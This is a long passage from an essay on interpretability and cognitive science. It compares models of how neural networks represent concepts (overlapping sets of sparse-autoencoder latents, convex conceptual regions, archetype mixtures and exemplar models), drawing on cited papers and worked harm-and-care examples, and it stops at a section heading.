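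When there is room, the networks give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, so that they don't interfere with each other. Features that rarely occur together may even get opposite directions. If a network stored harm and care that way, surgery's injury and healing would cancel, and the network would represent surgery as neither harm nor care. One would expect this only in a network trained on very few examples of surgery.

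Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat polygons are partly a quirk of their toy networks and say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

### Adding concepts together

With superposition, an activation vector is a sum with one term for each active concept, such as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The vector for an angry letter about a hospital bill would contain some of the anger direction and some of the medicine direction, without a separate direction for the combination.

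Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, looked for such sums in a vision transformer, a common type of image network. They used a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The vectors for the two single pictures added up to nearly the vector for the combined one. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and both. Over ten examples, the sum matched the combined picture significantly better than the two single pictures matched each other. Adding up the pixels instead gave a match no better than that baseline.

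Ten examples from one network are a small test. An elephant next to a ball is also an easy case because the two objects occupy different parts of the picture. Surgery would be harder because the same cut both injures and heals.

Superposition does not always mean overlap. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains why, using the example of on-or-off neurons that represent coloured shapes. For four colours and four shapes, a network could use sixteen neurons, one for each pair, or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a green square turns on two of them. It could also number the sixteen pairs in binary and use only four neurons.

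Only the eight-neuron code has overlapping sets, because green things and square things share the green squares. The sixteen-neuron and four-neuron codes both treat every pair as a separate item, as a partition would, even though the four-neuron code has the most superposition. A probe for "green" would succeed on the sixteen-neuron code too, by adding up the four neurons for green shapes. Olah concludes that there is a tradeoff between storing more concepts and combining them freely. With $m$ on-off neurons, a network can store about $m$ concepts that combine in every possible way, or exponentially many that never combine. It can store more than $m$ concepts and still combine some of them if only a few are active at a time. Superposition therefore supports a limited kind of overlap, in which a vector belongs to several sets out of a very large number.

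It also doesn't explain why the sets should have sharp borders. The features in the toy networks have values between 0 and 1, and their sums preserve the amounts. Sharp borders have to come from something else, such as the point at which a ReLU switches on.

### Concepts as sets of data points

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, build the sharp borders into their definitions. They define a concept $C$ as a set of data points, which here are activation vectors. A latent of a sparse autoencoder also picks out a set of data points, namely its receptive field $N_i$. Several latents together pick out the points on which all of them are active. For a group $M$ of latents, this set is

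$$\theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i.$$

An autoencoder has learned a concept to the extent that some $\theta_M$ matches $C$. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. Detection requires $\theta_M$ to contain all of $C$ except a part with zero probability. This condition is weak because a latent that is active on everything detects every concept. Separation requires $\theta_M$ to contain every member of $C$ and no other data point. A latent that is active when injury exceeds 1.5 separates harm, because it is active on assault, insult and surgery but inactive on bandaging and the friendly greeting.

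Approximation compares the two sets over the whole space, including places where there are no data. The group approximates $C$ to within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\nu(C \,\triangle\, \theta_M) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $C \,\triangle\, \theta_M$ contains the points that belong to exactly one of the two sets, with $\theta_M$ now extended to the whole space. The probability distribution $\nu$ says how much each part of the space counts, and the researcher has to choose it.

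### What flat borders can separate

Whether latents can separate a concept depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set, written $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the smallest convex region that contains it. For dots on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Let $D_C$ be the data points outside $C$. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can separate $C$ if and only if

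$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D_C)} = \varnothing,$$

where the bar means that the region includes its edge. The hull of the members and the hull of the non-members must stay apart. A latent has a flat border, so if all members are on its active side, every point between them is too. Likewise, every point between non-members is on the inactive side. A point in both hulls would have to be on both sides. If the hulls are apart, one can find the two points where they come closest and put the border halfway between them.

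With several latents, the condition is weaker:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D_C} = \varnothing.$$

Now the only requirement is that the members' convex hull contains no non-members. Non-members may surround the hull on all sides, because each latent can exclude a different group of them, and a finite number of latents is enough. But no number of latents can exclude a non-member inside the hull, since any latent that is active on all the members is also active on every point between them.

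On the injury axis, insult is at 2, assault at 4 and torture at 8. No single latent can be active on assault alone, because assault lies between insult and torture. Two latents can isolate it if one is active above 3.5 and the other below 6, since only assault activates both. Adding latents doesn't help with insulin. Too little or too much harms a diabetic patient, and the right dose lies in between. The hull of the harmful doses therefore contains a harmless one, so no group of latents that depend only on the dose can separate the harmful doses from the harmless one. A later layer could still solve the problem by computing how far the dose is from the right one, because the theorems apply only to the layer that the autoencoder reads.

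The theorems are about which latents could exist, but training may not find them. Their conditions are also easy to meet when there are few points and many dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 769 points into any two groups, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. Perfect separation of a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the network has the concept.

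### Regions without data

Separating the observed acts also doesn't determine how other points are classified. A cut-off at an injury of 1.5 separates harm from the other acts, but so does a cut-off at 0.1. Only the lower cut-off counts an unseen act at (1, 0), perhaps a tactless remark, as harm. Both count the point (50, −30) as harm, though no act would produce it. A researcher who has checked only the observed acts would report a perfect score for both cut-offs and have no reason to prefer either.

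Approximation does penalise a set for extending into empty space, provided that $\nu$ gives that space some weight. But it is much harder to achieve. According to Zhang and colleagues, groups of ReLU latents can approximate a concept as closely as one likes only if it is convex, apart from differences that have zero probability. They also give an upper bound on the error for a smooth, rounded convex region in $r$ dimensions. With $m$ latents, the bound shrinks in proportion to

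$$m^{-2/(r-1)}.$$

Halving the gap between a concept and the group of latents around it takes twice as many latents in three dimensions, 32 times as many in eleven, and $2^{50}$ times as many in 101. We therefore can't realistically expect a group of latents to fit tightly around a concept on all sides in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Counting the combinations

The advantage of combining latents is that a modest dictionary can describe a large number of concepts. If each concept has its own group of at most $k$ latents out of $d$, the number of concepts is at most

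$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}.$$

For 1,000 latents taken one or two at a time, this gives

$$1{,}000 + \frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2} = 500{,}500.$$

Groups of three raise the limit to more than 166 million. A codebook with 1,000 entries, by comparison, has 1,000 cells.

The number of usable concepts will be much smaller than this bound, which limits only the number of labels. Many pairs of latents are never active on the same input, so the labels for those pairs describe nothing, and different groups of latents may pick out the same inputs.

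### A lattice for harm and care

Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, is a systematic way to list the categories that overlapping sets create. It starts from a table of which objects have which attributes. A formal concept is a pair $(A, B)$ of a set of objects $A$, the extent, and a set of attributes $B$, the intent. The intent contains exactly the attributes that all objects in $A$ share, and the extent contains exactly the objects that have all the attributes in $B$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) applies formal concept analysis to language models.

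Take assault, insult, surgery and bandaging as the objects, and harm and care as the attributes. There are four formal concepts:

| Intent | Extent |
|---|---|
| none | assault, insult, surgery, bandaging |
| harm | assault, insult, surgery |
| care | surgery, bandaging |
| harm and care | surgery |

These concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a largest common subconcept (their meet) and a smallest common superconcept (their join). The meet of harm and care contains only surgery, the one act with both attributes, and their join contains all four acts.

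The table does not include "harm without care". Assault and insult share only the attribute harm, but surgery has it too, so a concept with the intent "harm" must include surgery. We would have to add "not care" as a separate attribute to get a harm-only concept in the lattice. A partition by exact membership already has a harm-only cell. The two models therefore differ on whether the part of one set that lies outside another is a category in its own right.

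Zhang and colleagues build the same kind of lattice with data points as objects and latents as attributes. For any concept, they collect the latents that are active on all of its members and find every point on which all those latents are active. This is the smallest set the latents can describe that contains the concept. If two concepts have the same smallest set, this description does not distinguish them.

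Xiong models each attribute as a direction with a threshold, so that the things with the attribute lie on one side of a flat border. The test used five groups of terms from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. GPT-4o chose attributes such as "can fly" and marked which things have them. The scores are F1 scores, defined as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

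where $P$ is the share of selected items that belong to the concept and $R$ is the share of the concept's items that the method selects. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, the average F1 was between 0.70 and 0.83, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for random directions. Since a language model supplied the labels, part of this may be agreement between language models about what animals are like.

The evidence for meets is weaker. For "dog" and "wolf", Xiong's method returned terms such as hound, terrier and beagle, and for "horse" and "zebra" it returned pony and stallion. A beagle is not a wolf and a pony is not a zebra, so these terms do not describe the intersection of each pair. The method takes the smaller of two graded scores for each attribute, so it probably finds things that resemble both categories.

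### Synthetic clusters, photographs and reviews

Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to test how well real latents identify concepts. Some were simple ReLU autoencoders, and others were Top-K autoencoders, which keep the $k$ most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. For each concept, the team ranked the latents by individual F1 score and measured the F1 of the best ones in combination.

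| Concept | Autoencoder | F1 with one latent | F1 with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.89 (seven) |
| Synthetic cluster surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.44 | 0.96 (three) |
| Synthetic cluster that overlaps one other | ReLU | 0.71 | 0.93 (four) |
| Synthetic cluster that overlaps three others | ReLU | 0.28 | 0.63 (five) |
| Photographs of tench | ReLU | 0.45 | 0.77 (five) |
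| Sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.54 | 0.59 (three) |

The synthetic clusters lie in a plane, and their scores come from the best of ten training runs. A cluster on the outer edge needed only one latent for a perfect score, as the separation theorems predict. But the cluster that overlaps three others was still hard to pick out with five latents, which is a problem for a model whose main advantage is supposed to be that it allows overlap.

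The photographs come from Imagenette, a collection with ten classes, including a fish called the tench. The image network DINOv3 turned them into vectors. The sentences come from Yelp reviews, and each is labelled with the star rating of the whole review. An angry review can include a neutral sentence about parking, so no method could score very highly on the sentences.

For 13 of the 15 classes and ratings, the best ReLU score required several latents. However, the best score overall came from a single Top-K latent in 12 of the 15 cases. Whether a Top-K latent is active depends on the scores of all the other latents, so its border can have many flat pieces. Each point can belong to at most $k$ receptive fields. With $k = 1$, the receptive fields would therefore partition the points that activate any latent.

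Competition between latents may do well in these two tests partly because the human concepts in them don't overlap. Every photograph in Imagenette has one class, and every review has one rating. The tests show that latents with overlapping receptive fields can jointly pick out a class, but they can't show that overlapping sets are better than a partition for concepts like harm and care.

A more informative experiment excluded photographs of tench from the autoencoder's training. The best combination of Top-K latents recognised tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when the training had included them. For ReLU latents, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74. Of the photographs the ReLU combination selected, 94% showed a tench, but it found only 61% of the tench photographs. These results are roughly what one would expect if latents are reusable sets, because a new concept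 can then be an intersection of existing sets. However, tench is the easiest class to separate in the DINOv3 vectors, so the scores for other classes might be lower.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the selected sets on artificial points outside the data, and 2.2% of the points fell inside the sets on Imagenette and 0.6% on Yelp. But most of the points lay in random directions and are probably easier to exclude than a realistic near miss. When they gave the artificial points more weight in choosing latents, the error on real photographs rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU autoencoders, so a set that better excludes unusual inputs can be less accurate on ordinary ones.

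### Overlaps in a language model

The language-model test used 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 tokens, with the first letter of each token as the concept. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest receptive field that contained at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. This field matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The field for "b" also contained "getBean" and "listBox", so the latent's concept was closer to "b near the start". Receptive fields may be sharp sets that differ from the ones people have words for.

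The intersection of all the latents that covered a letter contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 84% of cases for Top-K autoencoders and 99% for ReLU ones. Small omissions accumulate quickly. If ten latents each cover 90% of a concept and miss members independently at random, their intersection covers only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of it. Strict intersections therefore work only with a few well-chosen latents.

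The best evidence for overlapping sets comes from 120 pairs of latents that were active on the same tokens much more often than chance. For each pair, a language model wrote a short rule for the tokens on which both latents were active, and other rules for the tokens on which only one was. On new tokens, the rule for the overlap had an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs, compared with 1–4% for the parts outside the overlap. One latent responded to the names of ancient peoples and places, another to words for outdated things, and their overlap contained words like "ancient" and "fossil". A latent for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting overlapped in verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. Some overlaps had no pattern, including one from a pair whose latents were active together 18 times as often as chance.

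A partition by exact membership would treat "only the first", "only the second" and "both" as three cells of equal standing. In these data, "both" is often a recognisable category and the other two almost never are, as one would expect from a lattice with no harm-only concept. But graded prototypes could also explain this pattern. Zhang and colleagues note that the overlap usually contains the most typical tokens of both latents, while the remainders contain peripheral ones. If concepts are graded regions around a prototype, those peripheral tokens should also be hard to describe.

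### Lost amounts and convex regions

The most obvious complaint about on-off sets is that they discard magnitude. The harm latent from the earlier example has a strength of 2.5 on assault and 0.5 on insult, but both count equally as members of its receptive field. An input with a strength of 0.01 is also a member, while one with a strength of 0 is not, although the difference would hardly affect what the network does. Later layers receive the strengths themselves, so a description that keeps only the sets leaves out information the network can use.

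A defender can recover the amounts by adding more sets, such as the acts with an injury above 1.5, above 2.5 and above 3.5, but a nested family of that kind is a graded concept again. Xiong goes the other way and starts with grades. An object with vector $v$ has an attribute with direction $\ell$ and threshold $\tau$ to the degree

$$\sigma(\alpha(v \cdot \ell - \tau)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rise steeper, and in the limit the border is sharp. The lattice appears only after someone chooses the degree that counts as having the attribute. I think this concedes a good deal to the graded model, since the sharp borders then come from the analyst.

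The other difficulty is that the region where a group of ReLU latents is active is always convex, but a sensible concept may not be convex, as the harmful insulin doses show. The simplest remedy is to allow unions as well as intersections. One latent covers doses that are too low, another covers doses that are too high, and a dose counts as harmful if either latent is active.

A different encoder can do the same with a single latent. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents and $k = 2$, which fits the insulin case well. Let $x$ be the difference from the right dose, and let the latents have scores $1$, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. At the right dose the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the first latent is not among the top two and stays off. At $x = 2$ the scores are 1, 4 and 0, and at $x = -2$ they are 1, 0 and 4, so the first latent is active both times. Its receptive field has two separate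 pieces, with the safe doses between them.

These remedies make the overlapping-sets model more flexible and therefore easier to fit to any concept. With unlimited unions, one could draw a tiny set around each known member. A union of two sets is still a useful summary of harmful doses, because it can be used to predict whether new doses are harmful, but a concept that needed hundreds of sets would be no simpler than a list of cells in a partition.

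## The case for graded prototypes

An on-off set counts torture and insult as equal members of harm. A graded prototype can rank them, and it also explains why people agree on which examples of a category are good ones. Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is the best-developed geometric version of this idea. Researchers have since tested whether concepts in neural networks occupy convex regions, and whether a network places each case by its closeness to a few landmarks.

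### Conceptual spaces

A conceptual space is built from quality dimensions, such as weight, temperature and pitch, along which we can compare things. Dimensions that belong together form a domain, as hue, saturation and brightness do for colour. An object is a point in the space and a concept is a region. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) writes the whole space as a product of domains,

$$Z = Z_1 \times \dots \times Z_n,$$

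so the concept of an apple can have one region in the colour domain, another in the taste domain, and so on.

Gärdenfors's central claim is that natural concepts, roughly those with everyday words that people learn without much teaching, occupy convex regions. According to *The Conceptual VAE*, he supports this claim with evidence about how people divide up colours and with the fact that convex regions are relatively easy to learn. For example, a learner who has seen two shades of red can safely assume that the shades between them are red too.

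If membership falls with straight-line distance from a single prototype, the cases above any given grade form a ball, which is convex. Conversely, the average of the members of a convex region is itself a member, so it can serve as the prototype. Without convexity, the average may not be a member. In the insulin example from the case for overlapping sets, the average of a harmfully low dose and a harmfully high one may be exactly the right dose, which would be a bad prototype of harm.

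### Measuring convexity in networks

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in two ways. For the Euclidean score, they picked two inputs that a network puts in the same class, took ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activation vectors, and ran the later layers on each point. The score is the share of points that the network assigns to that class.

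The other score, the graph score, allows for curved data. Each activation vector is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and two members of a class are connected by the shortest path through these links. The score is the share of intermediate points on that path that belong to the class. A crescent-shaped class can have a high graph score and a low Euclidean one.

Tětková and colleagues compared networks from five fields before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a labelled task. One network classified photographs into 1,000 classes, and another sorted wrist-sensor recordings from 152 people into four levels of activity. The rest classified spoken digits, newsgroup posts on 20 topics and images of eight types of blood cell. All had first learned from data without these labels.

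Convexity was well above chance in all five fields, and fine-tuning generally increased it. Random labels would give a graph score of about one divided by the number of classes, or 25% for the four activity levels. The activity network's Euclidean score was about 80% in the first layer examined, even before fine-tuning. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be recognised better afterwards, but the correlations were only 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, so convexity accounts for about 5% of the variation. *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025) quotes one of the researchers, Lars Kai Hansen, suggesting that convexity may still be a useful indicator of what a model can learn. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also found that convexity correlates with agreement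 between image networks and people.

The classes in a classifier's last layer are always convex, like the token cells of a language model, so only the convexity scores from earlier layers are informative. Convexity in those layers isn't evidence for prototypes over the other models, since partition cells and the regions of ReLU latents can be convex too. The scores also reflect only whether a point is in the class, so evidence for graded membership would have to show that the network treats points near the centre of a region differently from points near its edge.

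The graph scores were below 100% even in the last layer, sometimes by a lot, which suggests that one prototype per concept may not be enough. For the activity data, Tětková and colleagues suggest that a class may consist of several separate clumps, each of which would need its own prototype.

### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They studied DINOv2, an image network trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It cuts a picture into patches and computes an activation vector for each patch. These vectors are called tokens, by analogy with the tokens of a text.

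The proposal starts from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For the token it is updating, a head gives every token $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$. It then outputs the weighted average of their value vectors $v_j$, which hold the information it can copy:

$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. A layer with several heads multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results. Multiplying by a matrix turns one hull into another, so the total is a sum of points, one from each head's hull. The set of all such sums is called the Minkowski sum of the hulls. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal line segment and a vertical one is a rectangle.

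Fel and colleagues propose that activation vectors in general have this form, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. The corners of the hulls are archetypes, and the archetypes that belong to one hull form a tile. An activation vector is then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \; \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1,$$

where $S$ is the small group of tiles in use, $T_i$ lists the archetypes in tile $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is the weight of archetype $a_j$. In their example, a token from a picture of a rabbit is close to "rabbit" in a tile of animals, to "brown" in a tile of colours and to "fluffy" in a tile of textures. The vector is the sum of these three contributions. Something between a rabbit and a hare would divide its weight in the animal tile between the two.

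Applied to harm and care, the hypothesis might give one tile for injury, with archetypes at (0, 0) and at torture's position (8, 0), and one for healing, with archetypes at (0, 0) and at bandaging's position (0, 4). The weights are as follows:

| Act | Position | Weight on torture | Weight on bandaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | (8, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Assault | (4, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Surgery | (3, 3) | 0.38 | 0.75 |
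| Insult | (2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Bandaging | (0, 4) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

This removes two difficulties with the simpler prototype model. In that model, torture had a harm grade of only 0.20 when the prototype was at assault, but here it has the highest weight. Lowering surgery's injury value also raised its care grade in the simpler model. With separate tiles, surgery's weight on bandaging stays at 0.75 when its injury value is lowered.

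But archetypes are extreme cases, so they may differ from prototypes in Rosch's sense, which are the clearest cases. People might well name assault before torture if asked for a typical harm. The weight on torture is also the injury value divided by 8, which is what one would get by measuring the vector along a direction. The hypothesis therefore makes the same predictions between the two archetypes as the view that concepts are directions, and the predictions differ only beyond the ends of that range.

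### From one image to a fixed set of archetypes

The argument from attention is simple and applies to language models as well as image networks, but it does not establish the full hypothesis. A head computes its value vectors from the tokens of the current input, so the archetypes in the proof are patches of one particular picture and change with each new picture. The hypothesis requires a fixed stock of archetypes, such as "rabbit" and "brown", that the network reuses across pictures, and weighted averaging does not guarantee that.

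The proofs cover only attention and linear maps, but a transformer also adds each attention output to the vector that was there before and then applies a non-linear layer. The proofs show that a head can reach every point of its hull if its attention weights can take every combination of values. In the version of DINOv2 studied, each head compares tokens using only 64 numbers per token, while a picture has 261 tokens. The weights therefore can't take every combination of values, and the proof guarantees only that the output is somewhere in the hull.

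Engineers can also build this structure into a network. *The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) describes an image network that must express each token as a mixture of 200 shared archetypes. It expressed a picture of a snake mainly as a mixture of two. This shows that a network can compute with archetypes, but ordinary networks have no such constraint.

### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues first looked for signs of the hypothesis in paths between pairs of tokens in DINOv2's last layer. Straight paths soon moved away from the vectors that real images produce, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. They take this as support for the hypothesis, since a sum of small moves within several hulls can look curved.

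The result could equally count against them. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. The hypothesis can still explain why straight lines stray from the real tokens if different tokens use different tiles, because a union of several Minkowski sums need not be convex, or if real images fill only a small part of the available region. But a single curved surface with no archetypes would produce the same two kinds of path, and a path made of short hops between real tokens can hardly stray far from them.

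The most striking evidence comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s. It finds a few archetypes, each a mixture of data points, and reconstructs every data point as a mixture of those archetypes. This is the Minkowski hypothesis with a single tile. With about ten archetypes per image, the method reconstructed the tokens as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents, eight of them active on each token.

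The ten archetypes only have to describe the 261 tokens of one image, whereas the autoencoder's dictionary of 32,000 has to serve all images. Fel and colleagues also found that the tokens of a single image vary mainly along a few directions, so any method fitted to one image at a time can describe them easily. Archetypal analysis is distinctive in requiring weights that are not negative and add up to 1. One could test whether this constraint matters by comparing ten archetypes with nine unconstrained directions fitted to the same image, since both span the same number of dimensions. If the archetypes did nearly as well, that would be good evidence for mixtures.

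Finally, the archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together. These groups appear as bright blocks when the table of joint activity is sorted by group. The hypothesis predicts blocks because it divides archetypes into tiles. But sorting brings out some blocks in almost any table of this kind. Archetypes in the same tile also share a fixed total weight, so more weight on one leaves less for the others, and it isn't obvious that they should be active together.

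Fel and colleagues call all of this preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They also point out that DINOv2 is a favourable case, because it was trained to score whole images against 128,000 prototypes and hidden patches against another 128,000. A network trained this way may well organise its vectors around landmarks even if other networks do not. Language models are trained to predict tokens, and the cells this produces in their last layer need not contain landmarks.

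### Many archetypes for the same shape

Even if the hypothesis is true, an analyst who sees only one layer's activation vectors may be unable to find the tiles. An equilateral triangle added to an upside-down copy of itself gives a regular hexagon, and so does the sum of three line segments of equal length at 60 degrees to one another. The analyst can't tell from the hexagon alone whether the network has two attributes with three extreme values each or three attributes with two each.

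Fel and colleagues prove the general point with a function $h$ that measures how far a shape reaches in each direction $u$. For a Minkowski sum, the reaches add up:

$$h_{\mathcal X}(u) = \sum_i h_{\mathcal P_i}(u).$$

The activation vectors give an analyst the total on the left, which can usually be divided among convex shapes $\mathcal P_i$ in more than one way. The paper's example is a rectangle, whose horizontal side can be cut into two shorter segments at any point, so infinitely many sets of tiles give the same rectangle. Even when the shapes of the tiles are known, their positions are not. If two tiles are always in use, adding a vector to every archetype in one and subtracting it from every archetype in the other leaves every sum unchanged.

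An analyst could use how often tokens fall in each part of the hexagon to help choose between the two answers, but only by assuming something about how the tiles vary, such as that they vary independently. Fel and colleagues would rather look at the attention weights and the earlier layers, where the contributions are still separate.

### Why steering towards an archetype has a limit

If a concept is a direction, one can always add more of it, but if it is a prototype, the effect should be strongest at the prototype and weaken beyond it. Suppose insult is at (2, 0) and the earlier harm prototype is at (4, 0). Adding 2 to the injury coordinate raises the harm grade from 0.67 to 1. Adding 6 moves the point past the prototype to (8, 0), and the grade drops to 0.20.

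With archetypes, the weights set the limit. Moving insult all the way to torture raises its weight on torture from 0.25 to 1. Going half as far again would raise that weight to 1.375 and lower the weight on (0, 0) to −0.375, and a mixture can't have negative weights. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why the benefits of steering with sparse autoencoders level off, or even reverse, at high strengths. They may be right, but large additions produce vectors unlike any the later layers saw in training, so steering should eventually fail under all three models. A better test is whether the effect peaks at the same place from different starting points, as it should if there is a landmark there.

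The edit also has to change only one tile. Moving surgery to (8, 0) would give it torture's injury value but erase its healing value, whereas an edit confined to the injury tile would move it to (8, 3). That requires knowing which archetypes belong to which tile, and a single layer's activations are not enough to determine this.

### Remembered examples instead of prototypes

An old objection from psychology is that graded judgments don't require prototypes at all. In exemplar models, people remember individual examples and compare each new case with all of them. Medin and Schaffer proposed such a model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky later gave it a general form. The probability of putting $x$ in category A rather than B is

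$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,a)}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{-c\,d(x,a)} + \sum_{b \in B} e^{-c\,d(x,b)}},$$

where the sums run over the remembered examples, $d$ is distance, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls. The formula contains no prototype, yet the probabilities are graded.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Medin and Schaffer designed to separate the two accounts. People learned to sort geometric figures that varied in form, size, colour and position. With the two values of each feature written as 1 and 0, the figures in category A were 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and those in B were 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. In A, 1 is the most common value of every feature, so A's prototype is 1111. The figure 1110 shares three features with the prototype and 1010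 shares only two. A prototype model therefore predicts that 1110 is at least as easy as 1010, but people did better on 1010.

The exemplar model explains why. Suppose that similarity halves with each feature on which two figures differ:

| Figure | Features shared with 1111 | Total similarity to A | Total similarity to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 0.65 |
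| 1010 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1111 (not learned) | 4 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The figure 1110 differs by one feature from two members of B, while 1010 differs from every member of B by at least two. A prototype model loses this information by averaging the examples.

The last row of the table weakens the most famous evidence for prototypes. MacLellan and colleagues also describe a 1977 study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, in which 108 people sorted descriptions of fictional members of two clubs. They were most accurate on the prototypes, even those they had never seen. An exemplar model could produce the same pattern without building up a prototype from the examples. In the table, it gives the unseen 1111 a higher probability than either of the learned figures, because 1111 is close to so many learned figures.

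A defender of graded concepts can accept exemplar models. In these models, membership still depends on similarity and comes in degrees, so they don't support sharp sets. They do cast doubt on the idea that a concept has a single central point. Intermediate models use a handful of prototypes per concept. A concept of harmful insulin doses, for example, could have one prototype for doses that are too low and another for those that are too high. MacLellan and colleagues propose a model that stores a tree of categories, from broad to very specific, and combines predictions from many levels. It fits the classic experiments at least as well as exemplar models do.

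Networks may use both exemplars and prototypes. When a prompt contains labelled examples, an attention head can compute Nosofsky's formula directly. If the head's value is 1 for each example of A and 0 for each example of B, and its scores fall in proportion to distance, then its output is exactly $P(A \mid x)$. The corners of the hull are then remembered examples, so the argument from attention supports exemplars at least as well as it supports archetypes. A network's weights cannot hold every training example separately, so the concepts it brings from training have to be summaries, though each summary may contain many landmarks. Methods such as SpaDE, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds vectors from learned prototypes, do not fix the number of prototypes per concept.

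### The guppy

Osherson and Smith raised a different problem in 1981. A guppy is not a very typical pet or a very typical fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. Under Zadeh's minimum rule, a guppy with a grade of 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish gets only 0.4 as a pet fish. Multiplying the grades gives an even lower result, 0.2.

Surgery raises the same problem. Its grades for harm and for care were both 0.37, so the minimum rule gives it 0.37 for "harm and care". Yet surgery is by far the best case in the example of an act that both injures and heals.

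One reply is that typicality differs from membership. A guppy is an atypical fish but fully a fish, and a pet guppy is fully a pet. Both membership grades are therefore 1, so the minimum rule correctly makes a pet guppy fully a pet fish. This reply defends the rule but somewhat weakens the case for prototypes, because distance from the prototype then measures typicality rather than membership, and membership needs a separate criterion.

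The geometric reply is better. It gives the combined concept a prototype of its own, which takes each dimension from the concept that cares about it. Harm's prototype has an injury of 4 and care's has a healing of 4, so the prototype for "harm and care" lies at (4, 4). Surgery is at (3, 3), a squared distance of 2 away, and its grade is

$$e^{-2/10} = 0.82.$$

The minimum rule went wrong because surgery got a lower score as harm for healing people, and a lower score as care for injuring them. Similarly, "pet" mostly concerns where an animal lives and "fish" what kind of body it has, so being unlike a dog doesn't lower the guppy's score as a pet. Conceptual spaces allow this because they keep domains separate, and the Minkowski hypothesis uses tiles to separate them.

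Some combinations also have properties that neither concept has on its own. Pet fish tend to be small and brightly coloured, although typical pets and typical fish are neither. A rule that only takes dimensions from the two prototypes can't produce this. People presumably know it from having seen pet fish, so the explanation again relies on remembered examples. A language model can learn it from text about aquariums.

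Recent measurements suggest that language models adjust each concept separately. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into others, such as prompts asking for a typical situation or the feelings the word evokes. They measured how far and in which direction each word's activation vector moved. The most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. A word's movement in one model helped to predict its movement in another, so the movements were not random. Hu and colleagues did not test combinations like "pet fish", but if adjectives act as these prompts do, no single "pet" shift will turn every animal into its domestic version.

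This makes it hard to treat a prototype as a fixed point in a language model. The problem is probably worse for "harm" than for "dog", because more abstract words moved in more varied directions. A prototype of harm measured from one set of prompts could be in the wrong place for another, and every grade that depends on distance from it would change. But the words' positions relative to one another were similar across models, so a graded model may work better if it compares a case with other cases in the same context instead of with a point fixed in advance.

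## Whether activation strength measures degree of membership

A graded model needs a number for how far each case belongs to a concept. Every latent in a network has a strength, and every activation vector extends some distance along every direction, but these numbers may not measure degree of membership. The harm latent in the two-axis example was five times as strong on assault as on insult only because the example defined it as a measure of injury. It doesn't follow that an insult is one fifth as much a harm as an assault.

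### Four readings of a stronger activation

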